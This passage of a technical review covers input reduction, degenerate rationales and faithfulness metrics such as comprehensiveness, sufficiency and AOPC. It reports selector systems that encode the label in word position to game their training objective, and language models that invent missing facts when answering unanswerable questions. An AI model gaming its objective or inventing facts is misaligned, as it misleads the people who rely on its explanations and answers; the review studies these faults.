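| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

LimitedInk's advantage over random words grows from three points at 20% of the text to about ten at 40%. After that its scores level off, slipping for negative reviews and rising a little for positive ones. Shen and colleagues infer that readers have most of the information they need at around 40%. Earlier studies on the same reviews mostly extracted 10% to 30% of the text, because their designers assumed that shorter rationales were easier to understand.

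The result at 10% is often the one that matters to people who cite the study. The safe reading is that LimitedInk's shortest rationales gave people no detectable help beyond what random words gave, not that they were worse than random words. With roughly 580 guesses on each side, a two-point gap is well within chance. Shen and colleagues do report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. The standard deviations they give for it, 0.71 and 0.54, are also too large for answers coded only as 1 or 2, so some third answer, perhaps the option to report an empty text, seems to have entered the calculation.

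The 40% figure also doesn't carry over easily to other texts. All the evidence comes from one dataset and one trained selector, LimitedInk, which does not delete words one at a time as input reduction does. The film reviews in this dataset are also long, averaging 728 words by Jain and colleagues' count, so a 10% rationale from an average review would contain about 70 words. People struggled with that much text, yet the single word "sleeping" was enough to reveal a contradiction. The number of words readers need therefore depends on the question they have to answer, and they need more to judge a long review that mixes praise, complaints and plot summary than to judge a single sentence.

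### Words that stay together

Jain and colleagues tested whether the same number of words is easier to use in one continuous passage or scattered through a text. They used 100 film reviews, showing about 30% of each, and 100 items from MultiRC, showing about 20% of each passage. In MultiRC, the reader decides from a passage whether a proposed answer to a question is true. Three annotators judged each item, and their majority label counted as the human answer. The annotators also rated readability from 1 to 5.

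The rationales came from human annotators, random selection, an older selector-and-predictor system, and the researchers' own method, FRESH. FRESH scores the words with one model, extracts the highest-scoring ones, and trains a second model on the extracts alone.

| Rationale | Films, accuracy | Films, readability | MultiRC, accuracy | MultiRC, readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0.99 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 4.16 |
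| Random, continuous | 0.84 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 0.65 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.39 |
| FRESH, continuous | 0.92 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.50 |

On film reviews, accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.84 when people saw consecutive random words instead of scattered ones. It reached 0.87 when the words were still scattered but better chosen. Readers can therefore use scattered words if they are the right ones, probably words of praise or complaint in film reviews. On MultiRC, neither continuity nor FRESH's selection brought people close to the 0.87 they reached with the passages that annotators had marked. Answering a true-or-false question about a passage requires particular facts, so continuous text that lacks them doesn't help.

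The readability ratings need careful interpretation for the same reason. Randomly chosen continuous passages from film reviews were as easy to read as the human rationales (3.80 against 3.82) because both are ordinary prose, so a high rating doesn't show that a passage was well chosen. On MultiRC, readers found the older system's continuous rationales easier to read than its scattered ones (3.63 against 2.19) and were more confident with them (2.90 against 2.45 on a four-point scale), but they were right less often (0.57 against 0.66). With 100 items, that drop in accuracy may be chance, but accuracy certainly did not rise with confidence.

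Methods that remove words one by one tend to break up phrases, because models can often do without the small words that join them. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes a similar procedure that deletes tokens from a language model's prompt as long as the model continues the text in the same way. On prompts taken from ordinary writing, it removed an average of 23.8 tokens. The tokens it could most often remove were all common function words and punctuation marks, although some function words tended to survive. "The", "of" and a comma carry little information on their own, but they show which words belong together, so removing them leaves the reader with a list of words.

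### The context a word needs

Continuity helps partly because people don't read words one at a time. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) show in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that this holds even when the explanation scores each word separately. They recruited 100 people through a crowdsourcing site and showed them 150 sentences from Wikipedia, with each word shaded by its importance to a fact-checking model. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it had been to the model. If people read the shading literally, only that word's shade should have affected the rating.

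The shading of neighbouring words also affected how important people rated a word. In the first experiment, where the importance scores were random, a strongly shaded word on the left tended to raise the rating of a moderately shaded word in the same phrase. For example, a strongly shaded "New" would make "York" seem more important. Strongly shaded neighbours outside the phrase made the word seem less important by contrast. Neighbours also mattered in a second experiment, which used Shapley scores, but the pattern of left and right influences changed, so the exact rule is uncertain. People also rated longer words differently from shorter ones with the same shading. They evidently assemble phrases from the highlights and then judge the phrases, so an isolated word is an awkward unit of explanation.

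One remedy is to show the whole text and highlight the rationale within it. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022) describes a test of this, in which raters judged whether a system's answer to a question was correct. Some raters saw a plain passage, others saw it with the rationale highlighted, and a third group saw the highlights plus notes supplying context. Highlights raised the odds of a correct judgement by about 27%, and highlights with notes by about 17%, but the difference between the two was not significant. Raters could already find the context in the passage, so the notes may have only given them more to read.

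Readers can't always make sense of highlighted words, even when they can see the full text. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare word highlights with written explanations of why a system had labelled product reviews as fake or genuine. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better), participants rated understandability at 1.31 on average. One participant asked for a short note beside each highlight saying why the word was relevant. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so a reader learns very little from a highlighted "great", even with the rest of the review in view.

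Some of that preference has other causes. The highlighted review that Naveed and colleagues print is missing its capital letters and punctuation, which makes it tiring to read regardless of the highlights. Participants' ratings of understandability and satisfaction were also almost perfectly correlated, so both may reflect a general liking for the written version. The written explanations were based on signs of fakery that people had named in interviews, and were not checked for faithfulness to a model. The study therefore shows that readers want to know why a word matters, but not that the sentences they preferred told them why.

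Larger units are an obvious compromise, but the best size is unsettled. When people were given a choice in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), 56.2% preferred highlights that mixed sentences with smaller units and 43.8% preferred whole sentences, a difference that could be due to chance. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which used a language model in place of human readers, reports that sentences were more useful than isolated tokens for predicting another model's answers.

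A readable rationale has enough words to settle the reader's question, keeps them in phrases, and includes or sits within the context that gives them meaning. Each of these requirements can conflict with faithfulness. To make "did" readable, a designer must restore words such as "Tesla", "spend" and "money", even though the model gave its answer without them. A reader who sees the longer version will understand the question but may well believe that the model used the added words. Highlighting "did" inside the full question avoids that mistake, but leaves the reader wondering why that word would lead any model to answer "Colorado Springs experiments".

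## Why models keep their answers on nonsensical inputs

Feng and colleagues suggested that a model would answer "Colorado Springs experiments" when the question is only "did" because it is overconfident on text unlike its training data, and because the importance of each word changes as other words disappear. Longpre and colleagues doubted the first reason. They also tested whether the fragments depend on quirks of one dataset, and came to suspect that the leftover words carry real information that people can't use.

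Any explanation has to account for both why the answer stays the same and why confidence stays high. The two may have different causes, because the film classifier would keep the label "positive" at a probability of 0.51 just as it does at 0.94.

### Overconfidence

Researchers usually train classifiers by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model to raise the sum of log f(y | x), where x is a training text and y its correct label. Moving a correct label's probability from 0.94 to 0.99 raises its term from −0.06 to −0.01, so higher confidence increases the sum even on texts the model already classifies correctly. Because every training text is a real text with a correct label, training never rewards the model for assigning low confidence to a text that has no correct label.

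Feng and colleagues connect this to "rubbish examples", a term from research on image classifiers. A rubbish example is an input that a person would say belongs to no class but that a model classifies confidently, as image classifiers sometimes do with pure noise. Reduced inputs fit the definition, since readers mostly fail on them while the model stays confident. But unlike noise images, which look nothing like real images, a rubbish question can differ from a valid one by a single deleted word, such as "Broncos" in the question about the practice ground.

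One version of this account is that the model overfits. Late in training, a model can keep improving its score on the training texts by making its probabilities more extreme, without getting more accurate on new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by running input reduction on copies of their SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results, so too much training is not the cause. They attribute the problem to the training objective, which stays the same throughout training.

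They also argue that the standard fix for overconfidence would not help. That fix rescales all of a model's outputs by one number so that its confidence matches its accuracy on average, and it does not treat nonsensical inputs differently. It also doesn't change which label the model ranks first. Input reduction stops only when the label changes, so with the same order of deletions it would end at the same fragment, and the model would report lower confidence in its answer.

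This suggests that overconfidence doesn't fully explain why models keep their answers. A classifier has to return some label even for an empty text. If the film classifier labels an empty review "positive", a positive review might shrink to nothing without changing its label, even if the classifier's confidence is modest throughout. Overconfidence explains why the model's confidence is 0.91 for "did", but the answer may stay the same just as much because it is the model's default for that paragraph.

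### Importance that shifts

Feng and colleagues were also puzzled that leave-one-out scores on a full text often pick out sensible words, while repeatedly deleting words based on the same scores leaves nonsense. They attribute this to the fact that deleting an unimportant word can reorder the scores of all the others.

In the QuickBooks question, the second deletion removed "QuickBooks" itself and sent "advertisement" from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Some invented confidences show how this can happen:

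| Words present in the question | Confidence in the original answer |
|---|---|
| "advertisement" and "QuickBooks" | 0.90 |
| "advertisement" only | 0.90 |
| "QuickBooks" only | 0.50 |
| neither | 0.90 |

"QuickBooks" scores 0 because the model's confidence is 0.90 with or without it, while "advertisement" scores 0.40. But once "QuickBooks" is deleted, "advertisement" also scores 0, because deleting it too leaves confidence at 0.90. Perhaps "QuickBooks", which is itself a company, pushes the model towards a wrong answer unless "advertisement" is there to counteract it.

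In general, the change in the score of word i when word j is deleted is

g(xᵢ | x) − g(xᵢ | x without xⱼ) = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ) − f(x without xⱼ) + f(x without both)

where f is the probability of the original label. With the invented numbers this is 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.90 + 0.90 = 0.40. Leave-one-out scores on the full text use the first three quantities but never the last one, so they contain no warning that a ranking is about to collapse.

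Feng and colleagues use the term "second-order sensitivity" when small changes in the text change the importance scores as well as the model's output. A change in the output alone is first-order sensitivity. Most neural networks do not add up separate contributions from individual words, although a coloured highlight makes it look as if they do. Their highlights describe only the exact text for which they were computed.

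Shifting importance can explain how a sensible ranking leads to a senseless remnant, but not why the model is still confident about that remnant. We don't need it to explain the Broncos question, because the first deletion already made that question unanswerable. The evidence is also only an illustration, so it doesn't show how often rankings shift this much.

### The same fragments from different models

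If confidence on nonsense were an accident of training, different models should reduce the same question to different fragments. Longpre and colleagues trained question-answering models repeatedly with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the training data. They then measured how much the fragments overlapped by dividing the number of shared words by the number of words found in either fragment, counting repeats. For example, "what did" and "what" overlap by 50%.

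They made the same comparison between types of model and between training datasets. DrQA is the older model that Feng and colleagues used for SQuAD.

| Models compared | Overlap of reduced questions | Overlap with random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 57.1% | 13.8% |
| DrQA and BERT | 32.1% | 12.6–14.2% |
| BERT and XLNet | 29.8% | 12.6–14.2% |
| DrQA and XLNet | 26.0% | 12.6–14.2% |
| BERT trained on different datasets (averages) | 30.6–40.3% | 7.7–19.4% |

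The fragments are clearly not random, but they depend a good deal on the model. Fragments from two types of model share about 30% of their words, roughly half the overlap between two training runs of one type. Longpre and colleagues' description of this as "invariance" to seed, architecture and training data is too strong.

Feng and colleagues had already found a related effect when they gave 50 reduced SNLI hypotheses from each of the three classes to a model with a different architecture. It made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. They report no comparable figure for random fragments. Other researchers had shown that SNLI hypotheses contain wording that often lets a model guess the label without the premise, so two models trained on SNLI could both have learned that wording.

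Longpre and colleagues designed their next test to rule out such dataset bias. For example, they trained one model on SQuAD and another on NewsQA, and used the NewsQA model to shorten 2,000 NewsQA questions. They then gave the SQuAD model the full questions, the shortened questions and random cuts of the same length. If the shortened questions relied on quirks of NewsQA, a model that had never seen NewsQA should do no better with them than with random cuts. Across combinations of datasets, the shortened questions closed 46.6% of the gap between random cuts and full questions. If random cuts gave an F1 score of 30 and full questions gave 70, shortened questions would give about 49.

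That rules out quirks of a single dataset as the whole explanation. But it does not support the paper's summary that models from other domains do "nearly as well" on reduced questions, since 46.6% is less than halfway. The models could also be using shortcuts that work on every dataset of this kind. In all of them the model picks a stretch of a supplied passage, so a rule such as "for 'who', choose the most prominent person" would work across datasets, but following it would not amount to reading the question.

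The case against overconfidence as an explanation is weaker. It rests on the finding that pretraining hardly lengthened the fragments, even though one study that Longpre and colleagues cite found pretrained models' confidence errors to be up to 3.5 times lower on unfamiliar data. But that study measured confidence on real texts from other sources. BERT was usually more confident on a reduced SQuAD question than on the original, which is consistent with overconfidence on nonsense, so better calibration on ordinary text evidently doesn't carry over to one-word questions. The agreement between seeds doesn't count against overconfidence either, because models with the same training objective could easily be overconfident on the same inputs.

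### Signals that people cannot use

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments may relate, at least in part, to useful signals that transfer between datasets but mean nothing to people. They borrow the idea from researchers who argued that some alterations to images fool a classifier by exploiting real regularities in the data.

More recent evidence shows that text people can't read can still be informative to a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for garbled versions of a passage that keep its content for language models. Given the garbled passages with the original questions, models recovered 82.0% of their normal accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of arithmetic problems. These strings differ from reduced inputs because the search aimed to preserve the passage's content, whereas input reduction aims to preserve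 only one answer and discards whatever it can.

A leftover word can help a model find the right place, as "news" did in the question about the last news cinema, but such signals can't explain every case. Once "Broncos" is removed, the remaining words fit either team, so they can't be why the model picks Stanford over San Jose. Most likely, the model favours one of the two places in the paragraph. Asking the same model where the Panthers practised would help show whether it had ever used the team's name.

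The account also doesn't identify the signals. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that common leftover words such as "what" and "who" appear so often in the original questions that their particular contribution is hard to measure. Even if "did" carries a useful signal, that would not explain why the model is more confident with that word alone than with the whole question.

### Training models to be unsure

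If the trouble is that training never rewards doubt, adding such a reward should help. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all their training texts, collected the fragments, and continued training with a second term in the objective:

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum is the usual one over real texts. The second runs over the fragments x̃ and contains the entropy H of the model's output, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible answers. For the film classifier, H is about 0.23 when the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they are equal. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

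Afterwards, the models were about as accurate on ordinary inputs as before. Accuracy rose from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD and changed by less than a tenth of a point on SNLI and VQA. The average fragment grew from 2.27 words to 4.97 on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI, and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. One SQuAD question that had shrunk to "Did" now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.52. Another had shrunk to "Who the defeat the" and now shrank to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game".

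Feng and colleagues then repeated both of their human experiments:

| Task | Human accuracy, before | Human accuracy, after | Preferred to random, before | Preferred to random, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70% | 62.75% |
| VQA | 40.60 | 51.85 | 61.60% | 61.88% |
| SNLI, entailment | 27.66 | 32.37 | 42.31% | 50.62% |
| SNLI, neutral | 52.66 | 50.50 | 50.64% | 58.94% |
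| SNLI, contradiction | 60.60 | 63.90 | 49.87% | 56.92% |

On SQuAD, readers regained about two fifths of the accuracy they had lost when the questions were first shortened. On SNLI the gains were small, and readers of the entailment fragments still did no better than guessing. Some of the SQuAD gain must come from having more words, and Feng and colleagues did not measure how well people answer random fragments of the new length. Readers' preferences are more informative, because they compared the reduced questions with random fragments of the same length. Readers now preferred the reduced SQuAD questions, so the remaining words were also better chosen.

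As a control, Feng and colleagues applied the same penalty to randomly shortened inputs. Ordinary accuracy did not improve, and the reduced inputs did not get longer. Training on broken text in general was therefore not enough, and the model had to become less certain about the particular fragments that input reduction finds. This supports the claim that the training objective is part of the cause, because changing the objective changed the behaviour. It does not explain why the model was confident about those fragments in the first place, since a penalty could suppress a useless habit or a useful signal equally well.

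Longpre and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by testing whether removing confidence on fragments harmed models elsewhere. If that confidence is purely a fault, removing it should do no harm and might help. They retrained models on six datasets with a simplified form of the penalty, using equal numbers of ordinary and reduced questions. In their own human test, the F1 score on BERT's reduced questions rose from 41.6 to 60.7, so the penalty worked again. They then tested each retrained model on its own dataset, on 12 datasets from other sources, and on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences to the paragraphs. The table gives changes in F1 points, with 95% confidence intervals for the other datasets.

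| Training dataset | Same dataset | Other datasets | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 ± 2.3 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 ± 3.5 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 ± 2.9 | −4.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −2.7 ± 1.1 | −0.6 |

Feng and colleagues tested accuracy only on the datasets they trained on, where the loss is close to zero. On other datasets, accuracy falls by an average of 2.7 points, mostly on TriviaQA and SearchQA. For three of the six training sets, the interval for this change includes zero. The model trained on SQuAD, the dataset that made reduced inputs well known, got better at resisting misleading sentences.

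The losses could mean that some fragments contain useful signals. Alternatively, the penalty may lower a model's confidence on any short or oddly worded question, including legitimate ones in other datasets. Penalising confidence on random fragments and measuring the same losses would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, making a model's reduced inputs easier to read did not make the model better at its task, so readable fragments are poor evidence that a model has learned to answer questions properly.

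### Rationales that encode the label

Selector-and-predictor systems also produce nonsensical rationales, but for a different reason. Input reduction gives a model trained on full texts a fragment unlike anything in its training data. A predictor trained together with a selector is trained on such fragments, and its confidence may be justified because the selector can encode the label in its choice of words.

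Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this degeneration and illustrate it with a toy case. There are two labels, and the full text always determines which is correct. The selector infers the label from the text, then passes on only the first word for one label and only the last word for the other. The removed words leave gaps, so the predictor can always infer the label from the remaining word's position. For the review of the Danish cast, the rationale would be "The" or "wonderful", and "wonderful" would be selected only because it comes last. The rationale is as short as possible and perfectly sufficient for the predictor, but the words themselves don't explain why the label is correct.

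Training encourages this because it rewards the pair for accuracy and brevity, and nothing checks the words left behind. Yu and colleagues therefore add a complement predictor, which sees only the unselected words and tries to predict the label from them. The selector now has to help the first predictor and make the second one fail. Formally, they require

H(Y | unselected words) ≥ H(Y | rationale) + h

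Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the label Y, and h is a fixed margin. The toy rationale violates this condition because the complement predictor still receives almost the whole text.

They tested the idea on beer-review sentences about appearance, with rationales of about eight words. They compared an earlier selector with their own "introspective" one, which first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that label to choose words. This design makes predictions more accurate but also makes cheating easier.

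| Selector | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Earlier design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Earlier design with complement control | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective with complement control | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The introspective selector without the control shows the clearest sign of using a code. Its rationales predict the label far better than random words do, but the words it leaves behind are also more informative than those left by random selection, which means it selected hardly any of the evidence. From a review that called a beer cloudy and "pretty gross", it selected ". looks", "no" and "no". With the control, it selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

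Complement control reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Accuracy from the unselected words is still 73.6%, compared with 51.3% if nothing useful remained. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people only the unselected words. With the controlled introspective selector, readers said they had too little to go on in 54.0% of cases, up from 43.5% with the earlier design. They guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, down from 63.5%.

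Stronger language models have made rationale selection worse. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT with a GRU, an older and much smaller kind of network, inside four selector-and-predictor systems. They measured how well the selected rationales matched human ones for comments on a beer's aroma. Replacing a three-layer GRU with BERT lowered the score by 12 to 18 points in all four systems, including a drop from 44.9 to 32.0 in the basic system.

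They also counted outright failures, in which the prediction was correct but the rationale contained at most a fifth of the words that people had marked and a large share of function words or punctuation. With the threshold for a "large share" set at 30%, BERT failed on 47.71% of the test reviews. But ordinary prose easily contains that many function words, and with a threshold of 50% the rate is 12.40%.

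Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the way BERT processes text. Each layer mixes information between all the words, and by the last layer the numbers representing different words are very similar. The selector then has trouble telling "aroma" from "the". They instead select words halfway through the network, before these representations become so similar, and discard irrelevant words in stages. This raised the match with human rationales to 64.0, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier system using BERT. The selections are therefore more plausible, but the method may not prevent codes, because by the middle of the network the representation of a selected word may already hold information from the discarded ones.

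### Language models and missing information

Unlike the film classifier, current language models can reply that a question has no answer. Researchers have tested whether they do so by giving them questions that lack essential information. These tests resemble input reduction, but the experimenter removes needed information once and checks for such a reply, whereas input reduction searches through many deletions for the ones that leave the answer unchanged. The questions also usually remain grammatical, so the results provide little evidence about how models handle one-word fragments.

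The broadest test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which covers 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, leaving only questions such as "How many apples does she have left?" Models often made up the missing facts and answered. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, even though their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt. A prompt describing when to abstain helped. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), 83 people recognised unanswerable questions of this kind more reliably than reasoning models did.

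Models often answer even after mentioning that information is missing. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that two open reasoning models mentioned missing information in 45.3% and 52.9% of incomplete problems but abstained in only 18.6% and 21.1%. Training the models to state whether a problem is answerable, and to stop if it isn't, raised abstention to 88.5% and 72.4%. Like the entropy penalty, this training had a drawback, because it lowered the share of complete problems answered correctly from 91.8% to 86.8% for one model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the other.

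The strongest models do better when the instructions explicitly allow them to abstain. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) used SQuAD 2.0, which adds to SQuAD questions that cannot be answered from the paragraph. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered between 8.50% and 11.26% of these, compared with 28.88% to 51.06% for open models without further training. A separate language model judged that the paragraph supported more than 90% of the two stronger models' answers marked wrong, so either the benchmark's labels or the judge must often be mistaken. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, ten models each chose "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was the right answer, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five.

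A model may abstain often without responding to what is missing. GPT-6 Astra, one of the ten models, also declined 38.8% of the answerable *EarthRecord* runs that asked it to recognise something. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions with and without the correct option. The models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions when the correct option was there, and removing it raised their abstention rates by only 5.05 percentage points on average.

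Language models may also keep an answer because they already know it or can work it out from the options, which older classifiers largely could not do. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked AI agents 18 questions about biological datasets. Agents running on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked which gene identifies a certain type of cell. The agent wrote that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". On ten gene questions, the researchers reversed the evidence in the data. Agents followed the new evidence in 58% of runs when the genes' names were visible and 93% when they were hidden. The agents' prior knowledge had been competing with the data. A model may therefore keep its answer after losing the evidence because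 of what it already knows, rather than because it is overconfident on strange text or detects a signal hidden in the remaining words.

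## How automated faithfulness scores are calculated

Automated faithfulness scores rate an explanation by how much the model's output changes when a program removes words from the text. The scores differ in which words the program removes and what the result is compared with, so the same set of highlighted words can score well on one and badly on another.

### Keeping the rationale or taking it out

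The two best-known scores come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, calls them widely adopted. As before, f(y | x) is the probability the model gives its original label y when it reads the text x. If R is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without R)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | R alone)

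A faithful rationale should score high on comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed, and low on sufficiency, meaning the model keeps most of its confidence when given only the rationale. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a more sufficient rationale gets a lower score.

For a one-word rationale, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out score, so "Danish" in the invented film review has a comprehensiveness of 0.48. If the classifier gave 0.90 to "Danish" alone, the word's sufficiency would be 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04. Both scores can be negative, because removing words sometimes raises a model's confidence.

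Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define it as

1 − max(0, f(y | x) − f(y | R alone))

so the 0.04 becomes 0.96 and higher is better. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, ignore confidence altogether. Their sufficiency is 1 if the rationale alone keeps the label and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over rationale lengths and texts. Comprehensiveness varies too. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop by the original probability, so a fall from 0.52 to 0.26 counts as 0.50 instead of 0.26. A sufficiency of 0.9 is therefore excellent in one paper and terrible in another, and readers need to check the formula before comparing numbers.

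Even with the signs settled, the two scores can disagree, because comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the highlighted words, while sufficiency tests whether those words are enough to produce it. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for the classifier to make the same prediction, highlighting only "wonderful" gives perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero.

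Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They use a small artificial model with four input features, with scores scaled so that the full input scores 1. Highlighting features 2 and 3 gives a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while highlighting features 3 and 4 gives 0.70 and 0.95. Because lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness, the first highlight ranks higher on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues don't regard either score as a faulty version of the other. A highlight doesn't show which of the two properties it is meant to have, so the people who use it have to decide which one they need.

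### One review, masked word by word

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show how the other scores work with an example in *Robust Infidelity*. A classifier labels the excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive. They rank its words by importance with integrated gradients, a gradient method, then replace them one at a time with a symbol for an unknown word, starting with the most important.

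| Words masked | Latest word | Probability of positive | Drop from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.991 | 0 |
| 1 | beautiful | 0.976 | 0.015 |
| 2 | images | 0.964 | 0.027 |
| 3 | solemn | 0.717 | 0.274 |
| 4 | The | 0.860 | 0.131 |
| 5 | and | 0.948 | 0.043 |

The comprehensiveness of the top three words is 0.991 − 0.717 = 0.274. Calculating their sufficiency would require the classifier's output for "beautiful images solemn" alone, which Crothers and colleagues don't give.

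Comprehensiveness depends heavily on how many words the rationale includes. It is 0.027 for the top two words and 0.131 for the top four. A method that scores every word therefore needs a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, and also offer a score that averages over several cut-offs.

That score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If a graph shows the model's confidence falling as words disappear, a curve that drops early leaves more area above it. For the first L words in the ranking,

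AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(y | x) − f(y | x without the top k words)], for k = 1 to L

Researchers usually average the result over all the texts in a dataset. For the review, with L = 5,

AOPC = (0.015 + 0.027 + 0.274 + 0.131 + 0.043) / 6 = 0.490 / 6 ≈ 0.082

The sum has five terms but is divided by six because Shanklin and colleagues' version of the formula starts at k = 0, where nothing has been removed and the drop is zero. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out that step and divides by the number of removals, which would give 0.098 here.

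DeYoung and colleagues remove percentages of the text instead of single words, because their documents range from a sentence to a full medical article. For comprehensiveness, they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. For sufficiency, they keep only those tokens and average in the same way. Edin and colleagues instead calculate averaged sufficiency by removing words from the least important upwards, which is the same calculation as comprehensiveness with the ranking reversed.

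The removal method also affects the scores. When Crothers and colleagues deleted the words in the same order instead of masking them, the probability of positive was 0.986, 0.964, 0.880, 0.942 and then 0.946. The comprehensiveness of the top three words falls to 0.111 and the AOPC to about 0.04. Both are less than half their values under masking, although the classifier, the review and the ranking are the same.

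### Counting words until the label flips

Another way to avoid choosing a cut-off is to mask words in order of importance until the predicted label changes. Crothers and colleagues use this score, which they call fidelity, because it is simple and has no settings to choose. For K texts,

fidelity = 1 − (1/K) × Σ (words masked when the label flips / words in the text)

A high score means that masking a small share of each text's words was enough to change the label. If masking "solemn" had turned the review negative, three of its six words would have been masked and the review would have scored 0.5. But the probability of positive never falls below 0.717, so the label never changes. Such a text is treated as if all its words had to be masked, so it scores 0, the worst possible result. The score doesn't reflect the 0.274 drop in probability that comprehensiveness measures.

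The best possible score depends on the length of the text. Even if masking one word flips the label, a six-word review can't score above 0.83, whereas a hundred-word review can reach 0.99.

An average can also mix two very different groups of texts. On the dataset that contains this review, a BERT classifier had a fidelity of 49.1%, so the average share of masked words was 50.9%. But the label never changed in 35% of the texts, each of which counts as 100% masked. In the other texts, the label must have changed after an average of about 24% of the words were masked.

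Other researchers report the share of masked words itself, which they call "decision flip – fraction of tokens". A lower share is better. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that the explanations that score best on this measure may have the worst sufficiency.

### Why a raw score needs a baseline

An AOPC of 0.082 is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect ranking would have scored on the same classifier and review. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models, each a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1.0 when all the features are present, and for both the list of weights is a perfect explanation. Removing features one at a time, from the heaviest down, lowers the first model's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's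 output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are equally accurate, so the gap reflects only how evenly the weights are spread in each model.

The way a model combines features makes a bigger difference. Edin and colleagues describe a model that adds 0.7 to its output if either of two features is present, and 0.3 if either of two others is. Its AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6, depending on the order in which features are removed. If the model instead needs both features in each pair, the range is 0.65 to 0.925, so even the worst ranking for the second model scores higher than the best ranking for the first.

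Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could give for this model and text, and rescale:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

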